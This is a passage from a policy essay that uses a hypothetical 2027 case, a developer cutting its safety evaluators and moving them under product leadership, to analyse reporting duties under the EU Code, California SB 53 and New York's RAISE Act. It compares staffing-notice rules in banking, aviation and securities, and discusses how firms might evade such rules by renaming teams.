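Neither state requires the company to report the cut. Its next summary of risks from internal use is due in New York by 30 April, on the quarterly timetable that the National Law Review describes, but the summary doesn't have to include the number of people who assessed those risks.

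### 21 March: the evaluators move under the head of product

On Sunday 21 March, the head of product takes over both the evaluation group and the vacant monitoring job. The presumption in Measure 8.1 now clearly does not apply, because the executive who monitors risk also runs product development.

The framework promised an independent monitor and a group outside the product organisation, and the company now has neither. This is the clearest ground for a reassessment in the example, because the company would find it hard to argue that the loss doesn't materially undermine adherence to the framework. The assessment was arguably due earlier, when the executives settled on the plan.

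The Code doesn't specify who carries out a Framework assessment. The head of product, as the new monitor, could therefore write the review of his own appointment. The company's assurance function ought to check his work, but the Code doesn't require it to approve the assessment first.

In California and New York, the company owes no notice or reassessment, but it is breaking its published framework. If the new text binds the company from its approval on 31 March, the breach lasts ten days. Penalties in both states depend on severity, so the penalty for such a short breach would probably be small. The company could have avoided the breach by approving the new text before moving the group.

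### 31 March: the company approves a new framework

The new text makes the head of product responsible for monitoring and places the evaluators in his organisation. This change is the first event for which the rules set firm dates.

**The AI Office, by 7 April.** Measure 1.4 allows five business days from the moment the framework is confirmed. The chapter's glossary, by Samwald and colleagues, defines "confirmed" but not "business day", and leaves open whether the day of approval counts. The EU's general regulation on time limits, No 1182/71, excludes the day of the event, weekends and public holidays. It governs acts of the EU institutions, so it applies to the Code only by analogy, but it is the natural rule to use. The five days then run from Thursday 1 April to Wednesday 7 April, skipping the weekend. Counting 31 March, the day of approval, would bring the deadline forward to 6 April,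 and a cautious company would use that date.

Easter makes no difference here, because Easter Monday falls on 29 March. But if the company had approved the text on Friday 19 March, before the move, the fifth weekday afterwards would have been Good Friday, 26 March. The deadline would then have been Tuesday 30 March if Good Friday and Easter Monday don't count as business days.

The AI Office should learn from the changelog both that there is a new reporting line and why. Under the chapter's recitals, the Office must treat what it receives as confidential in line with Article 78 of the AI Act. It could ask questions in the eight days before the release, but the Code doesn't require the release to be delayed until it gets answers.

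Measure 1.1 sets a two-week minimum between confirming a framework and releasing a model. The rule most naturally concerns a company's first framework, which this company confirmed long ago. On a stricter reading, each model needs a framework that was settled two weeks before its release. The deadline would then be 1 April, which the company meets with a day to spare. Approval on 2 April would have pushed the release to 16 April.

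**If the change is material, the developer must inform the public by Friday 30 April**, 30 days after 31 March. The 30-day rule has the same wording in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and in the text published by the New York State Senate.

Neither law defines "material modification", a gap the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes in SB 53, so the company could argue that the edit only changes reporting lines and is not material. That argument would be weak, because the edit removes a promise that the people who judge the risk would not work for the people who sell the product. Even if the company were right, it would still have to publish its framework under the general duty, but it would have no deadline and would not have to justify the change.

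The statutes also leave room to argue about when the 30 days begin. A company might approve a text on 31 March that takes effect on 1 May, and claim that it "makes" the modification only on 1 May, which would move the deadline to 31 May. The Code avoids this problem by counting from approval.

### 15 April: the new model goes on sale

The company may release the model 15 days before it has to publish the framework under which the model was tested. By then, the head of safety will have been gone for 45 days.

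Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have the new Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report should show both the head of product's role and the smaller team. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. The fifteenth weekday after 15 April is Thursday 6 May, which is Ascension Day, a public holiday in Belgium, so a count on the Brussels calendar would end on 7 May at the earliest. Until the full report arrives, the AI Office would have only the interim version, so it might not learn until 56 days after the cut that there were just 18 evaluators.

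The Code also requires a full risk assessment before the release, but that assessment covers the new model. It doesn't establish whether the older model is still safe enough to sell with 18 evaluators and no independent monitor.

California and New York both require a transparency report on or before 15 April, but because of the 30-day allowance, a reader who looks up the framework that day may find the old one, with its independent evaluation group. If the company writes in the report that it "followed its framework", meaning the new text, the statement would be true but could still break both states' bans on misleading statements. The company can remove this risk by publishing the new framework along with the model, and it has little reason to wait, since it finished the text two weeks earlier.

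### The same events with the framework left alone

Now suppose that everything happens on the same dates except that nobody rewrites the framework on 31 March.

Three deadlines no longer apply, because the company has modified no document. It has no update to send to the AI Office on 7 April, and neither state requires publication by 30 April. The duties attached to the April release and the summaries of internal use remain, because none of them depends on an edit.

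The Code's reassessment duty also still applies, because it depends on the company departing from its framework, whether or not the company edits the document. The assessment should lead to an update, which would start the five-business-day period. A company that ignored the grounds for reassessment would next have to carry out an assessment on 1 October 2027, a year after the older model went on sale and 194 days after the evaluators moved. The AI Office could notice the departure earlier by comparing the April Model Report with the framework it already holds.

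In exchange for the deadlines it escapes, the company takes on these risks:

- **Breaking its own framework.** In the version with a rewrite, the company is arguably in breach for ten days. Now the breach starts on 21 March and continues until the company either restores the old arrangement or changes the text.
- **False statements.** If the April transparency report credits an evaluation group outside the product organisation, as the framework does, the statement is false. A company that never revised the old wording is quite likely to copy it.
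- **An out-of-date framework under the Code.** The description of who is responsible for risk is wrong, contrary to Measure 1.3, and Measure 8.1 offers no presumption to fall back on. The loss of the presumption comes from the move itself, so rewriting the framework wouldn't have saved it.

California could seek $1 million for the breach of the framework and another $1 million for the false statement. New York could seek $1 million for the breach and, if a court treated the false statement as a subsequent violation, $3 million for the statement. The rough maximum is therefore $6 million, about 1.2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold, but it could be higher if either state counted a continuing breach more than once.

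New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. If it had been law in this example, the company could have been fined up to $25 million for the 25 days between the move and the release, compared with up to $10 million for the ten days before a rewrite. The bill would also mandate annual outside audits and require a senior officer to certify filings. With the head of safety gone, that officer might well be the head of product.

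The company faces all of this exposure because its old framework was specific. If the framework had only vaguely promised oversight by senior leadership, the reorganisation would not have breached it or required the company to rewrite it. The company would still not get the presumption under the Code, and the AI Office could still argue that the framework was no longer adequate.

### The five events side by side

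The table assumes that the company rewrites its framework. If it doesn't, the 31 March row becomes "nothing" in all three columns. "Arguable" means that a duty depends on a contested word or on facts that the company judges first. "Nothing" means that the company owes no notice and no reassessment, though it may still be breaking its own framework.

| Event in 2027 | EU Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
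|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: head of safety resigns, post stays empty | Arguable: Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | Nothing: § 22757.12(b)(2) covers only changes to the framework | Nothing, unless she was a listed contact (§ 1428(2)) |
| 11 March: evaluation group falls from 40 to 18 | Arguable: Framework assessment (Measure 1.3); new assessment of the older model (Measure 7.6) | Nothing: § 22757.12(b)(2) doesn't cover staffing | Nothing: § 1421(2)(b) doesn't cover staffing |
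| 21 March: head of product takes the group and the monitoring job | Reassessment: Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | Nothing, but a breach of the framework (§ 22757.12(a)) | Nothing, but a breach of the framework (§ 1421(1)) |
| 31 March: company approves the new framework | Notice: AI Office by 7 April (Measure 1.4) | Arguable: publication by 30 April if material (§ 22757.12(b)(2)) | Arguable: publication by 30 April if material (§ 1421(2)(b)) |
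| 15 April: new model goes on sale | Notice: Model Report by 15 April, or 6 May with an interim version (Measure 7.7). Reassessment: new model only (Measure 1.2) | Notice: transparency report by 15 April (§ 22757.12(c)) | Notice: transparency report by 15 April (§ 1421(3)) |

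## Would a duty to report staffing and governance changes be too intrusive?

The company in the last example lost its head of safety and more than half of its evaluators without clearly having to report either event. A legislature could change that with an event trigger. A developer would have to tell a regulator within a few days when a senior safety post fell vacant, when its evaluation staff shrank sharply, or when the power to stop a release changed hands. Companies could object that this intrudes on how they run themselves, and the objection combines several claims:

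- Hiring, firing and reporting lines are matters for directors and executives, not for officials.
- A notice identifies someone who has left, perhaps after a dispute or because of illness.
- Companies will put off useful reorganisations to avoid the questions that a notice would bring.
- Regulators don't have enough expert staff to make sense of the notices.
- In the United States, forcing a company to make statements can violate the First Amendment.

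Developers have had little reason to argue that a duty to report safety staffing changes would be too intrusive, because none of the AI laws covered so far clearly requires such notices. The arguments come from disputes about related rules. When Meta refused to sign the EU Code, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. That objection could apply to Commitment 8, since the Act doesn't specify who in a company should monitor risk, but he didn't single out governance. xAI sued California at the end of 2025 over a law on disclosing training data, arguing in part that it compelled speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

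### Regulating the developer as an organisation

Whether a company's structure should be left to its management is partly a question of principle. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the fullest answer, arguing that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, whereas most proposals apply to particular models or uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also prefer to decide which companies a law covers by how much they spend, rather than by the computation used to train their models. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers any company that spends more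 than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

The rest concerns what the law should look at. Among the risks that rules about models would miss, they include a developer that "secretly or opaquely abolishes a core internal governance mechanism". They also point out that a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of its maker's later actions, while a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A model on sale is more like the bank's product. In the case of the 40-person group, the model stayed the same while the people who could have restricted it left.

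If a product's safety depends on the organisation behind it, officials have a legitimate interest in that organisation, though this doesn't by itself justify letting them decide who works there. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible rules, from disclosure, to a required chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. They endorse only transparency requirements of some kind, and say it is "not obvious how, if at all" to regulate matters such as governance procedures. Requiring a company to report a vacant post would be one of the lighter rules in this range, because the company only has to disclose a fact.

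They also suggest that developers report at regular intervals and, between reports, disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or substantially increase the risk of severe harm. Their examples are decisions about models and training, but cutting evaluators from 40 to four could also qualify if those evaluators ran the safeguards.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their approach. The first is that a developer might split its research spending among several companies to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to many small developers that a spending threshold misses. They concede that rules about large companies wouldn't be enough in that case and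 say they have no very good answer.

The heavier duties in the state laws depend on revenue, so a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing would be exempt from them, no matter how few people it employed on safety.

Other critics think disclosure requirements are too weak. The advocacy group ARI claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have dropped or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside rule prevented this. The developers would dispute some of that, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. ARI wants rules on whether safety practices are adequate, and a notice of a vacancy would not show whether they are.

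### British banks

The United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is one of the most intrusive regimes for senior staff, and covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, and it began in 2016. A bank generally needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. It must also keep a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and tell the regulator within seven business days when one of them leaves.

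Approval takes time. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the regulator's latest quarterly figures show that it decided 99.7% of applications within the legal limit of three months and 94.7% within two months, the shorter limit that the government has proposed. Firms acknowledged that decisions were coming faster but complained that the forms were too long and required documents of little value.

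The regime also limits how long someone can fill a senior post without approval. Under the old rule, a stand-in could serve for 12 weeks, and the firm had to have a replacement approved by then. Since 24 April 2026, the firm has had 12 weeks to submit an application, and the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides. Some firms asked for six months. The FCA refused because it didn't want people doing these jobs for long without approval, and it thought 12 weeks was enough for firms with good succession plans. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SM&CR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the larger banks and insurers, received similar requests.

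Under these rules, the company whose head of safety resigned on 1 March 2027 would have had to report her departure by 10 March. If it had appointed a stand-in on the day she resigned, it would have had until 24 May to apply for approval of a successor. It could still have released its model on 15 April, as long as somebody was in her post by then.

The UK government now wants to halve the burden of the regime. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out its plans and summarises 58 responses to a consultation. Many of the complaints concerned certification, the yearly check that firms must carry out on staff below the senior level. Firms with many certified staff said it meant thousands of assessments a year, and several thought the certificate had become a formality. The government intends to remove certification from the statute and let the regulators write a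 lighter replacement.

The government plans to let the regulators accept a notice instead of approval for some senior manager posts, a change many respondents had requested for lower-risk functions. Firms that have needed approval for a decade therefore see notification as relief. The comparison with AI developers is limited, because an American one would be comparing notification with no duty at all rather than with approval.

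There is less evidence of the regime's benefits than of its costs. The government says ten years of experience show that several of the statutory requirements don't further improve governance or conduct. The FCA reports that respondents to an earlier discussion paper broadly agreed that the regime is effective, but that is opinion. A minority of those who responded to the government warned that with fewer approvals, regulators would see less senior manager turnover and lose insight into firms. This suggests that information about turnover is useful, though nobody has counted the failures it helped to prevent.

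One of the April changes would work badly for AI. British firms now have up to six months to report a change in who is responsible for what, and if there were several changes they need only send the latest version. Under the same rule, an AI developer that released a model every three months could release two before the regulator learned that the head of product had taken over risk monitoring. If the developer reversed the decision before reporting it, the regulator might never find out, although British firms must still keep a full record.

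### US airlines

American airlines have a rule much closer to the one an AI law might copy. The eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* gives the current text, section 119.65 of the federal aviation regulations. Each of the larger airlines must have qualified people serving full-time as:

- director of safety;
- director of operations;
- chief pilot, for each category of aircraft;
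- director of maintenance;
- chief inspector.

An airline may have "equivalent positions" under other titles. It must list the names of the people in these positions in its manual and notify the responsible office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "within 10 days of any change in personnel or any vacancy". Smaller commuter and charter operators, which must fill only three positions, have the same deadline. The notice doesn't delay an appointment because it comes after the change, but an airline needs the FAA's permission to appoint someone who lacks the required experience.

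The paperwork costs very little. In its *Supporting Statement A*, an estimate that US agencies must prepare when they collect information, the FAA expected larger airlines to send 20 notices a year. Each would take half an hour of clerical time, and together they would cost $245.10 a year, or about $12 a notice. The FAA expected smaller operators to send another 120, at a total cost of $5,336.

The estimate of 20 notices a year looks too low. The same document counts 68 larger airlines, which would have at least 340 of these posts between them, so the average holder would have to stay for 17 years. If the average were three years, there would be about 113 notices a year, which would still cost less than $1,400 in total. The estimate dates from around the end of 2020, and the FAA has since revised it, according to ClassWeekly's *Federal Aviation Regulation Part 119 Certification*. The number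 of airlines has also changed, to 90 according to the Federal Register (2024). None of this would make the notices a serious expense.

The FAA's *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69* (2012), guidance for inspectors that expired a year later, noted that no rule limited how long an airline could leave a management post vacant. It said that a vacancy should last only as long as the airline reasonably needed to fill the post, and that 10 to 60 days was current practice. The airline's notice of a vacancy was supposed to identify the post and explain what the airline was doing about it. With that information, a regulator can tell a normal search from a stalled one.

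The FAA doesn't seem to have measured whether the notices make flying safer. It argues more generally, in *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders*, that airlines can improve safety by addressing the organisational problems that may lead to accidents. That is a reason to watch how an airline is organised, but it doesn't show what a few dozen notices a year contribute. Their effect would be hard to separate from everything else that has made airlines safer.

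### US listed companies

Listed companies in the United States have less time than airlines and must report publicly. Under item 5.02 of Form 8-K, they have four business days to report that a director or one of certain senior officers has left, including the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and the other highly paid executives named in the company's yearly pay disclosures. The company doesn't have to explain why an officer left, but if a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, it must describe the disagreement.

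Several thousand companies are listed, so the rule must produce thousands of public reports a year. Companies have filed them on this timetable since 2004. The form is short, and most of the burden is probably lawyers' time and the attention that follows. The rule benefits investors, who all learn at the same time that a finance chief has left, and was never meant to make products safer.

The list of officers therefore leaves out most of the relevant people, so if OpenAI and Anthropic went public, they would rarely have to report that a head of safety had left.

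| | UK banks | Larger US airlines | US listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts covered | Designated senior management functions | Five posts or their equivalents | Directors and top officers |
| Approval before appointment | Usually | Only for candidates who lack the required experience | No |
| Deadline after a departure | Seven business days | Ten days | Four business days |
| Who learns of it | The regulators, and the public through a register | The FAA | Everyone |
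| Due date if the holder left on Monday 1 March 2027 | 10 March | 11 March | 5 March |

### Why an AI rule would be harder to write

Airlines all fly and maintain aircraft, so the FAA can list five posts and expect each airline to recognise them. AI developers have no agreed list of safety posts. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and several heads of safety work, and xAI planned to have "risk owners". A law that required notice when the "head of safety" left would cover only some of these.

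Many of the airline posts also require a licence. An older copy of the rules in OMB.report's *Section 119.69(e)(3)* requires a director of operations to hold an airline transport pilot certificate and have three years of managerial experience, and a chief inspector to have held a mechanic's certificate for at least three years. No comparable qualification exists for someone who evaluates AI models. But that copy does not require a licence for the director of safety, the airline post most like an AI head of safety. The general rule is that the person must be qualified through training, experience and expertise, and the ten-day notice works for that post without a licence.

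The FAA can also approve a different set of posts for an airline that is organised differently. The titles go into that airline's operations specifications, the document that sets the terms on which it may fly. An AI regulator could ask each developer to list who performs certain functions, such as monitoring risk, deciding on releases, leading evaluations and responding to misuse. The EU Code's four responsibilities would be a reasonable starting list of functions. An official could still find it harder to check that a listed executive really monitors risk than to check that an airline has a chief pilot.

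AI regulators can also do less with the information. A British bank needs authorisation and an airline needs a certificate, so the agency that receives a worrying notice can restrict the business. No American agency licenses AI developers. The closest equivalent is New York's disclosure statement, whose contact list covers the people who answer official letters.

The hardest gap to fill is the reporting of staff numbers. Airlines must have "sufficient" qualified personnel, but their ten-day notice covers only changes in the listed posts. The British notices and item 5.02 also concern individuals. These regimes are good precedents for reporting that a head of evaluation has left, but they offer very little support for reporting that her team has shrunk from 40 people to 18.

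### Privacy and useful reorganisations

Officials rarely need the sensitive details of a departure. The names are often already public, since several safety staff who left xAI and OpenAI announced their own departures. The FAA collects the names of airline managers and describes none of its questions as sensitive, though it does not promise airlines confidentiality.

Requiring companies to give reasons for a departure would be more intrusive. American brokerage firms must file a form when a broker leaves, and explain why if they dismissed the broker. Brokers regularly bring defamation claims over the wording. An AI notice could avoid this by recording only the post, the date and who is doing the work now. A regulator checking that someone is reading misuse alerts doesn't need to know why the previous person stopped.

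Security is another reason to keep the notices private. A public list of the people who guard a model's parameters, or who can stop a release, would help a foreign intelligence service find people to bribe or threaten.

The evidence that notices would discourage useful reorganisations is weak, because the nearest evidence is about approval requirements rather than notices. British respondents told the UK government that removing some approvals would make internal moves and succession planning easier. A notice wouldn't delay either. But a developer that expected headlines after every notice, like those about OpenAI's preparedness team, might postpone merging two teams that would work better together.

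Some reorganisations ought to be discouraged. If a company drops a plan because it can't explain who would read the misuse alerts afterwards, the plan was probably bad. A more serious worry is that companies would avoid creating senior safety posts so that they never have to report a departure. Requiring every developer to say who performs each function on a fixed list would reduce that incentive.

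The duty could also leave out changes that are clearly good. For example, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work in November 2026. That was a large internal change, but a regulator did not need a warning about it. It would be worth reporting if the company moved those staff back.

### Who would read the notices

Whether a regulator could handle the notices depends on how many it would get. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten, and one of their reasons for regulating only those companies is that officials with technical skill are scarce. If ten developers each listed five functions and the average person stayed in the role for two years, the regulator would get 25 notices a year, or about one a fortnight, few enough for one official to read.

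The cost to developers would be small even if each notice took $10,000 of careful legal work, about 800 times the FAA's figure for airlines. A developer would then pay $25,000 a year, which is 0.005% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

Officials would need skill to understand the notices. "The head of biological evaluations left on 1 March" means little to an official who doesn't know what she did or whether her deputy can do it. The official would have to compare the notice with the developer's framework and its last report on the model, and then ask questions. New York's small office could do this for a few developers if the notices were specific, but probably couldn't if each one contained 30 pages of general reassurances.

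A different kind of regulator might have more of the necessary skill. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run body that oversees American stockbrokers, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry. An article in Lawfare proposes a similar body for AI. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and its decisions could be appealed to a government supervisor and the federal courts. The article says the executive branch is considering the idea.

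Such a body could pay for experts whom a state agency can't afford. Because companies would help govern it, only its permanent staff should see the notices, so that companies can't read their competitors'. Critics worry that the industry would capture the body or that its rules would stifle companies. According to the article, careful design can deal with both problems.

Notices can be useful even if nobody reads them when they are filed. After an incident, investigators would have a dated record of which posts were vacant, and a company that had filed a false notice would find it hard to explain.

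### Free speech

American courts are more willing to let a state require companies to disclose facts than to express opinions. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that required online companies to assess how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the state on request. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on a contested subject.

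The free-speech objection has more force against a reassessment duty with published conclusions than against a notification duty. A notification would state facts, such as that the head of evaluations left on 1 March and that her deputy is acting in the post, whereas a published reassessment would state a disputed judgement, such as that the company's model is still safe without her. The objection might also apply to the justification that SB 53 requires for a material modification.

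Confidential filings seem safer still. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's free-speech objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The precedent isn't decisive, because courts have long allowed more compelled disclosure in securities law than elsewhere, and the assessments in *NetChoice* were confidential too. Still, a short factual notice to a regulator would be the hardest version of the duty to strike down.

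### Lighter versions of the duty

A legislature that accepted some of these objections could still choose among several weaker duties.

Confidential notice would remove most of the risk of press coverage, protect staff and make the law easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. But outsiders would know no more than they do now. Journalists uncovered much of what the public knows about safety teams at OpenAI, and they would not be able to put pressure on a regulator that ignored a confidential notice. The regulator could still publish a yearly count of vacancies and how long they lasted, without naming anyone.

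Limiting the duty to listed posts would make it clear and inexpensive to comply with, as the airline rule is. The British experience with certification is a good argument against extending the duty much further down the hierarchy, since yearly checks on thousands of people created work that many firms considered pointless. But a rule about posts would miss a deep cut in the staff who work under them.

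Officials would not be running the company if it only had to notify them after a change, because it would already have acted. But the notice could arrive after the next model was released. In the example from 2027, the evaluators moved under the head of product on 21 March and the new model went on sale on 15 April. A 30-day deadline would have fallen on 20 April, five days after the release. A better rule would make the notice due within a fixed period or before the next release, whichever came first.

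Thresholds would limit which staff cuts companies had to report. The federal WARN Act, a precedent in American employment law, requires larger employers to give workers and state and local officials 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. It generally applies when at least 50 people, making up at least a third of a site's workforce, lose their jobs. Congress has thus already decided that some staffing decisions are not purely a matter for management, although it did so to protect workers. The 22 evaluators in the example are too few to trigger the Act.

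An AI rule could use the one-third fraction without the minimum of 50. If the trigger were the loss of a third of the evaluation staff within 90 days, a 40-person group would reach it with 14 departures. But a company could stay below the trigger by making smaller cuts every three months. It could go from 40 to 27, then to 19, then to 13, losing two-thirds of the group in about six months without any single cut reaching a third. A 12-month period would catch this at the second cut.

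A reporting threshold would sometimes catch harmless staff cuts, for instance when a company has automated the work, as Anthropic did with some of its red-teaming. The company could explain this in a sentence. The duty would require only that explanation, and the company would still decide how many evaluators to employ.

The most useful light duty would probably be a confidential notice, due within ten days or before the next release, whichever is sooner, covering changes to a short list of functions and any loss of a third of the evaluation staff within a year. New York's office might be able to introduce much of it through the disclosure form, without a new statute. The company in the 2027 example would have reported the vacancy by 11 March, the cut by 21 March and the move under the head of product by 31 March. The regulator would have had 15 days to ask questions before the model went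 on sale, and the company would not have needed permission for any of the changes.

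## Can developers evade such duties by renaming teams and posts?

A company that wanted to avoid filing even a short, confidential notice could try relabelling. This means changing what it calls its teams, posts or reporting lines so that it appears to meet a rule, or to fall outside it, when the actual work doesn't match the label.

### Three manoeuvres

A company can keep a post but remove its authority and staff. Suppose a law requires notice when the head of safety leaves. The company keeps her, but lets the head of product settle every disagreement about release dates and moves 36 of her 40 staff to other work. The law would require no notice because she still holds the post. Outsiders would struggle to notice the change, since it might involve only one meeting and some transfers.

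A developer can also disguise the loss of a team as a merger. It could announce that its 40 evaluators are joining 100 product testers in a new "Safety and Quality" group of 140. If 30 of the evaluators then look for ordinary bugs, only ten people still test for dangerous abilities, but under a rule that counted the members of the safety team, the team would appear to have more than tripled. Genuine mergers look much the same from outside, as the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team showed.

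The remaining option is for the company, before any reorganisation, to write its framework so loosely ("qualified staff", "senior leadership") that no later change is material. A company that already has a specific framework can loosen it with one published edit, then reorganise repeatedly without modifying it again. The main obstacle is New York's requirement to describe governance "in detail".

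### The honest rename

Rules tied to team names also burden companies that have done nothing wrong. If a developer renames its Safety Evaluation group "Frontier Risk" and keeps the same 40 people, head and powers, the group would count as closed under a rule written around the old name. If the rule also required a new assessment of every model on sale, and the tests took the 20 business days that are considered appropriate for most risks under the EU Code, the group would spend 800 working days in total confirming results it already had. That would probably leave less time for testing the next model. Officials who received many such notices might also stop reading them carefully.

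The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses this problem in *Changes to quality assurance program*, a rule for companies that package and transport radioactive material. A company needs approval before it makes a change that reduces the commitments in its approved programme, but it can make other changes without approval and report them every 24 months. Replacing a specific job title with a generic one is not a reduction, "provided that there is no substantive change" to the post's functions or reporting responsibilities. The same condition applies to simplifying organisation charts. A company may also reorganise without approval if the people responsible for quality assurance keep their authority and enough independence from cost and schedule considerations.

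NRC's version for the Department of Energy's planned waste repository exempts generic titles and charts without that condition. The new titles must still make the post's function clear, but the department could more easily argue that a change of title was harmless even when the job had also changed. An AI rule could copy the wording with the condition, though 24 months would be far too long to wait for the report.

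### Overtime pay and the sudden supply of managers

The best measurements of relabelling come from American labour law. Employers must pay one and a half times the normal rate for hours beyond 40 a week, unless the employee has a fixed salary of at least a set amount and mainly does executive, administrative or professional work. This minimum was $455 a week from 2004 until 2020. Under *Job titles insufficient* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a title alone doesn't exempt anyone, so exemption already also depends on the work people do.

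Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023), in *Too Many Managers*, tested whether employers give employees managerial titles to avoid paying overtime anyway. They used online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018, which Burning Glass Technologies had collected from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. Their main sample was 450,025 full-time jobs paying within $50 of the overtime threshold. They counted a title as managerial if it contained one of seven words, such as "manager", "coordinator" or "lead".

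Salaried jobs with managerial titles made up 1.4% of the advertisements in the $25 band just below the threshold and 6.9% in the band starting at it, almost five times the share. (The paper also calls this a 485% increase, but those shares give about 390%.) Controlling for employer, year, pay, and required education and experience reduces the difference to 1.5 percentage points on a base of 1.9%, an increase of about 80%. An earlier draft of *Too Many Managers* (Cohen, Gurun and Ozel, 2021) put the increase at 89%. The direction is secure, but most of the fivefold difference disappears with controls.

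Three comparisons support the explanation that employers were avoiding overtime pay. The jump didn't appear at $405 or $505, in the five states that set their own thresholds, or among jobs paid by the hour or day, where a managerial title can't remove the right to overtime. Cohen and colleagues also identified 830 advertisements with odd titles, including "carpet shampoo manager" and "director of first impressions" (a front-desk clerk). Salaried jobs with such titles were 139% more common just above the threshold than just below it. Employers that advertised suspicious jobs were also more likely to face federal enforcement for breaking the same law.

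The study is a working paper without peer review. It covers only advertisements that stated the pay, which employers do voluntarily, and has no data on what the people hired actually did. Some of the jump may also be lawful, since an employer with a real manager on $440 could raise her pay to $455 and properly stop paying overtime. The share of salaried managerial jobs drops from 2.8% to 1.4% just under the threshold, which fits lawful raises as well as it fits employers retitling jobs to avoid overtime. Lawful raises are a less likely explanation for the carpet shampoo managers.

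In a case against Family Dollar, a chain of discount shops, a court did look at the work. The company's "store managers" worked 60 to 90 hours a week, mostly stocking shelves, running tills and cleaning. The plaintiffs claimed that managing took five to ten of those hours. The court ruled that the titles didn't describe the jobs and awarded 1,424 employees $35 million, an average of about $24,600.

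The law in that case depended on employees' duties, but employers still relabelled jobs. Cohen and colleagues point out that outsiders can check a salary but usually not a person's duties, so the title is often the only visible sign of those duties. A requirement to report changes in AI safety functions would have the same problem.

### Compliance that is mostly for show

Research on discrimination law describes a slower version of the same thing. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman argued in a 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, that American civil rights law banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers worked out for themselves what the term meant and how to measure compliance. Her later book, *Working Law*, says that virtually all companies now have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented,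 especially in senior jobs. She attributes part of this to broad, ambiguous law that leaves managers to decide what it means in daily practice. Her explanation is plausible, but continued underrepresentation doesn't show that the policies did nothing, since it could have been worse without them.

American law often reduces a company's liability if it can show that it has "effective" internal compliance structures, such as codes of conduct and training. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) found little evidence that these structures deter misconduct, and a growing body of research suggesting that they don't and may largely be window dressing. Krawiec argues this is because the signs of an effective system "are easily mimicked", while courts and regulators find real effectiveness hard to judge, especially after the fact. In one case she cites, a hospital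 escaped punitive damages because of its antidiscrimination policy, grievance procedure and diversity training.

Krawiec doesn't claim that such structures are useless, and she thinks most managers want to prevent violations. Her article reviews other people's research, which is now more than 20 years old. She also worries that honest companies must buy expensive programmes of doubtful value because the law punishes companies without them.

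No published study appears to have measured whether AI developers change titles or team names in response to the new laws, so the case that they would is an inference from other employers with similar incentives. Some of the findings suggest that AI developers would do less of this than those employers. Cohen and colleagues found fewer suspicious jobs where workers were better educated and where employers competed harder for them, and both conditions describe the market for AI evaluators. But employees with false managerial titles lost overtime pay, whereas an evaluator moved to product work on the same salary loses no pay and the risk falls on other people, so she has less reason to complain.

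### Triggers defined by function

The obvious remedy is to base the rule on what people do. After the Enron scandal, Congress required listed companies to disclose whether they had an ethics code for their main financial officers "or persons performing similar functions", so a company can't escape the duty by giving its finance chief another title. A nuclear storage rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lets a company organise its quality assurance in various ways, so long as the people who do it have the required authority and freedom, and those responsible for it can go directly to the managers they need.

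Whether renaming a team or post avoids the duty can depend on how the rule is worded. For example, a title-based rule might require a developer to notify a regulator within ten days if it closes its safety evaluation team or leaves the position of team head vacant. A function-based rule might require the same notice if the power to delay a release, or the job of running a listed safety test, passes to someone else or lapses.

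Suppose that on 1 June 2027 a developer disperses its 40 evaluators, renames its 25 product testers "Safety Evaluation" and gives their manager the title "head of safety evaluation".

| | 31 May | 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Team called "Safety Evaluation" | 40 evaluators | 25 product testers |
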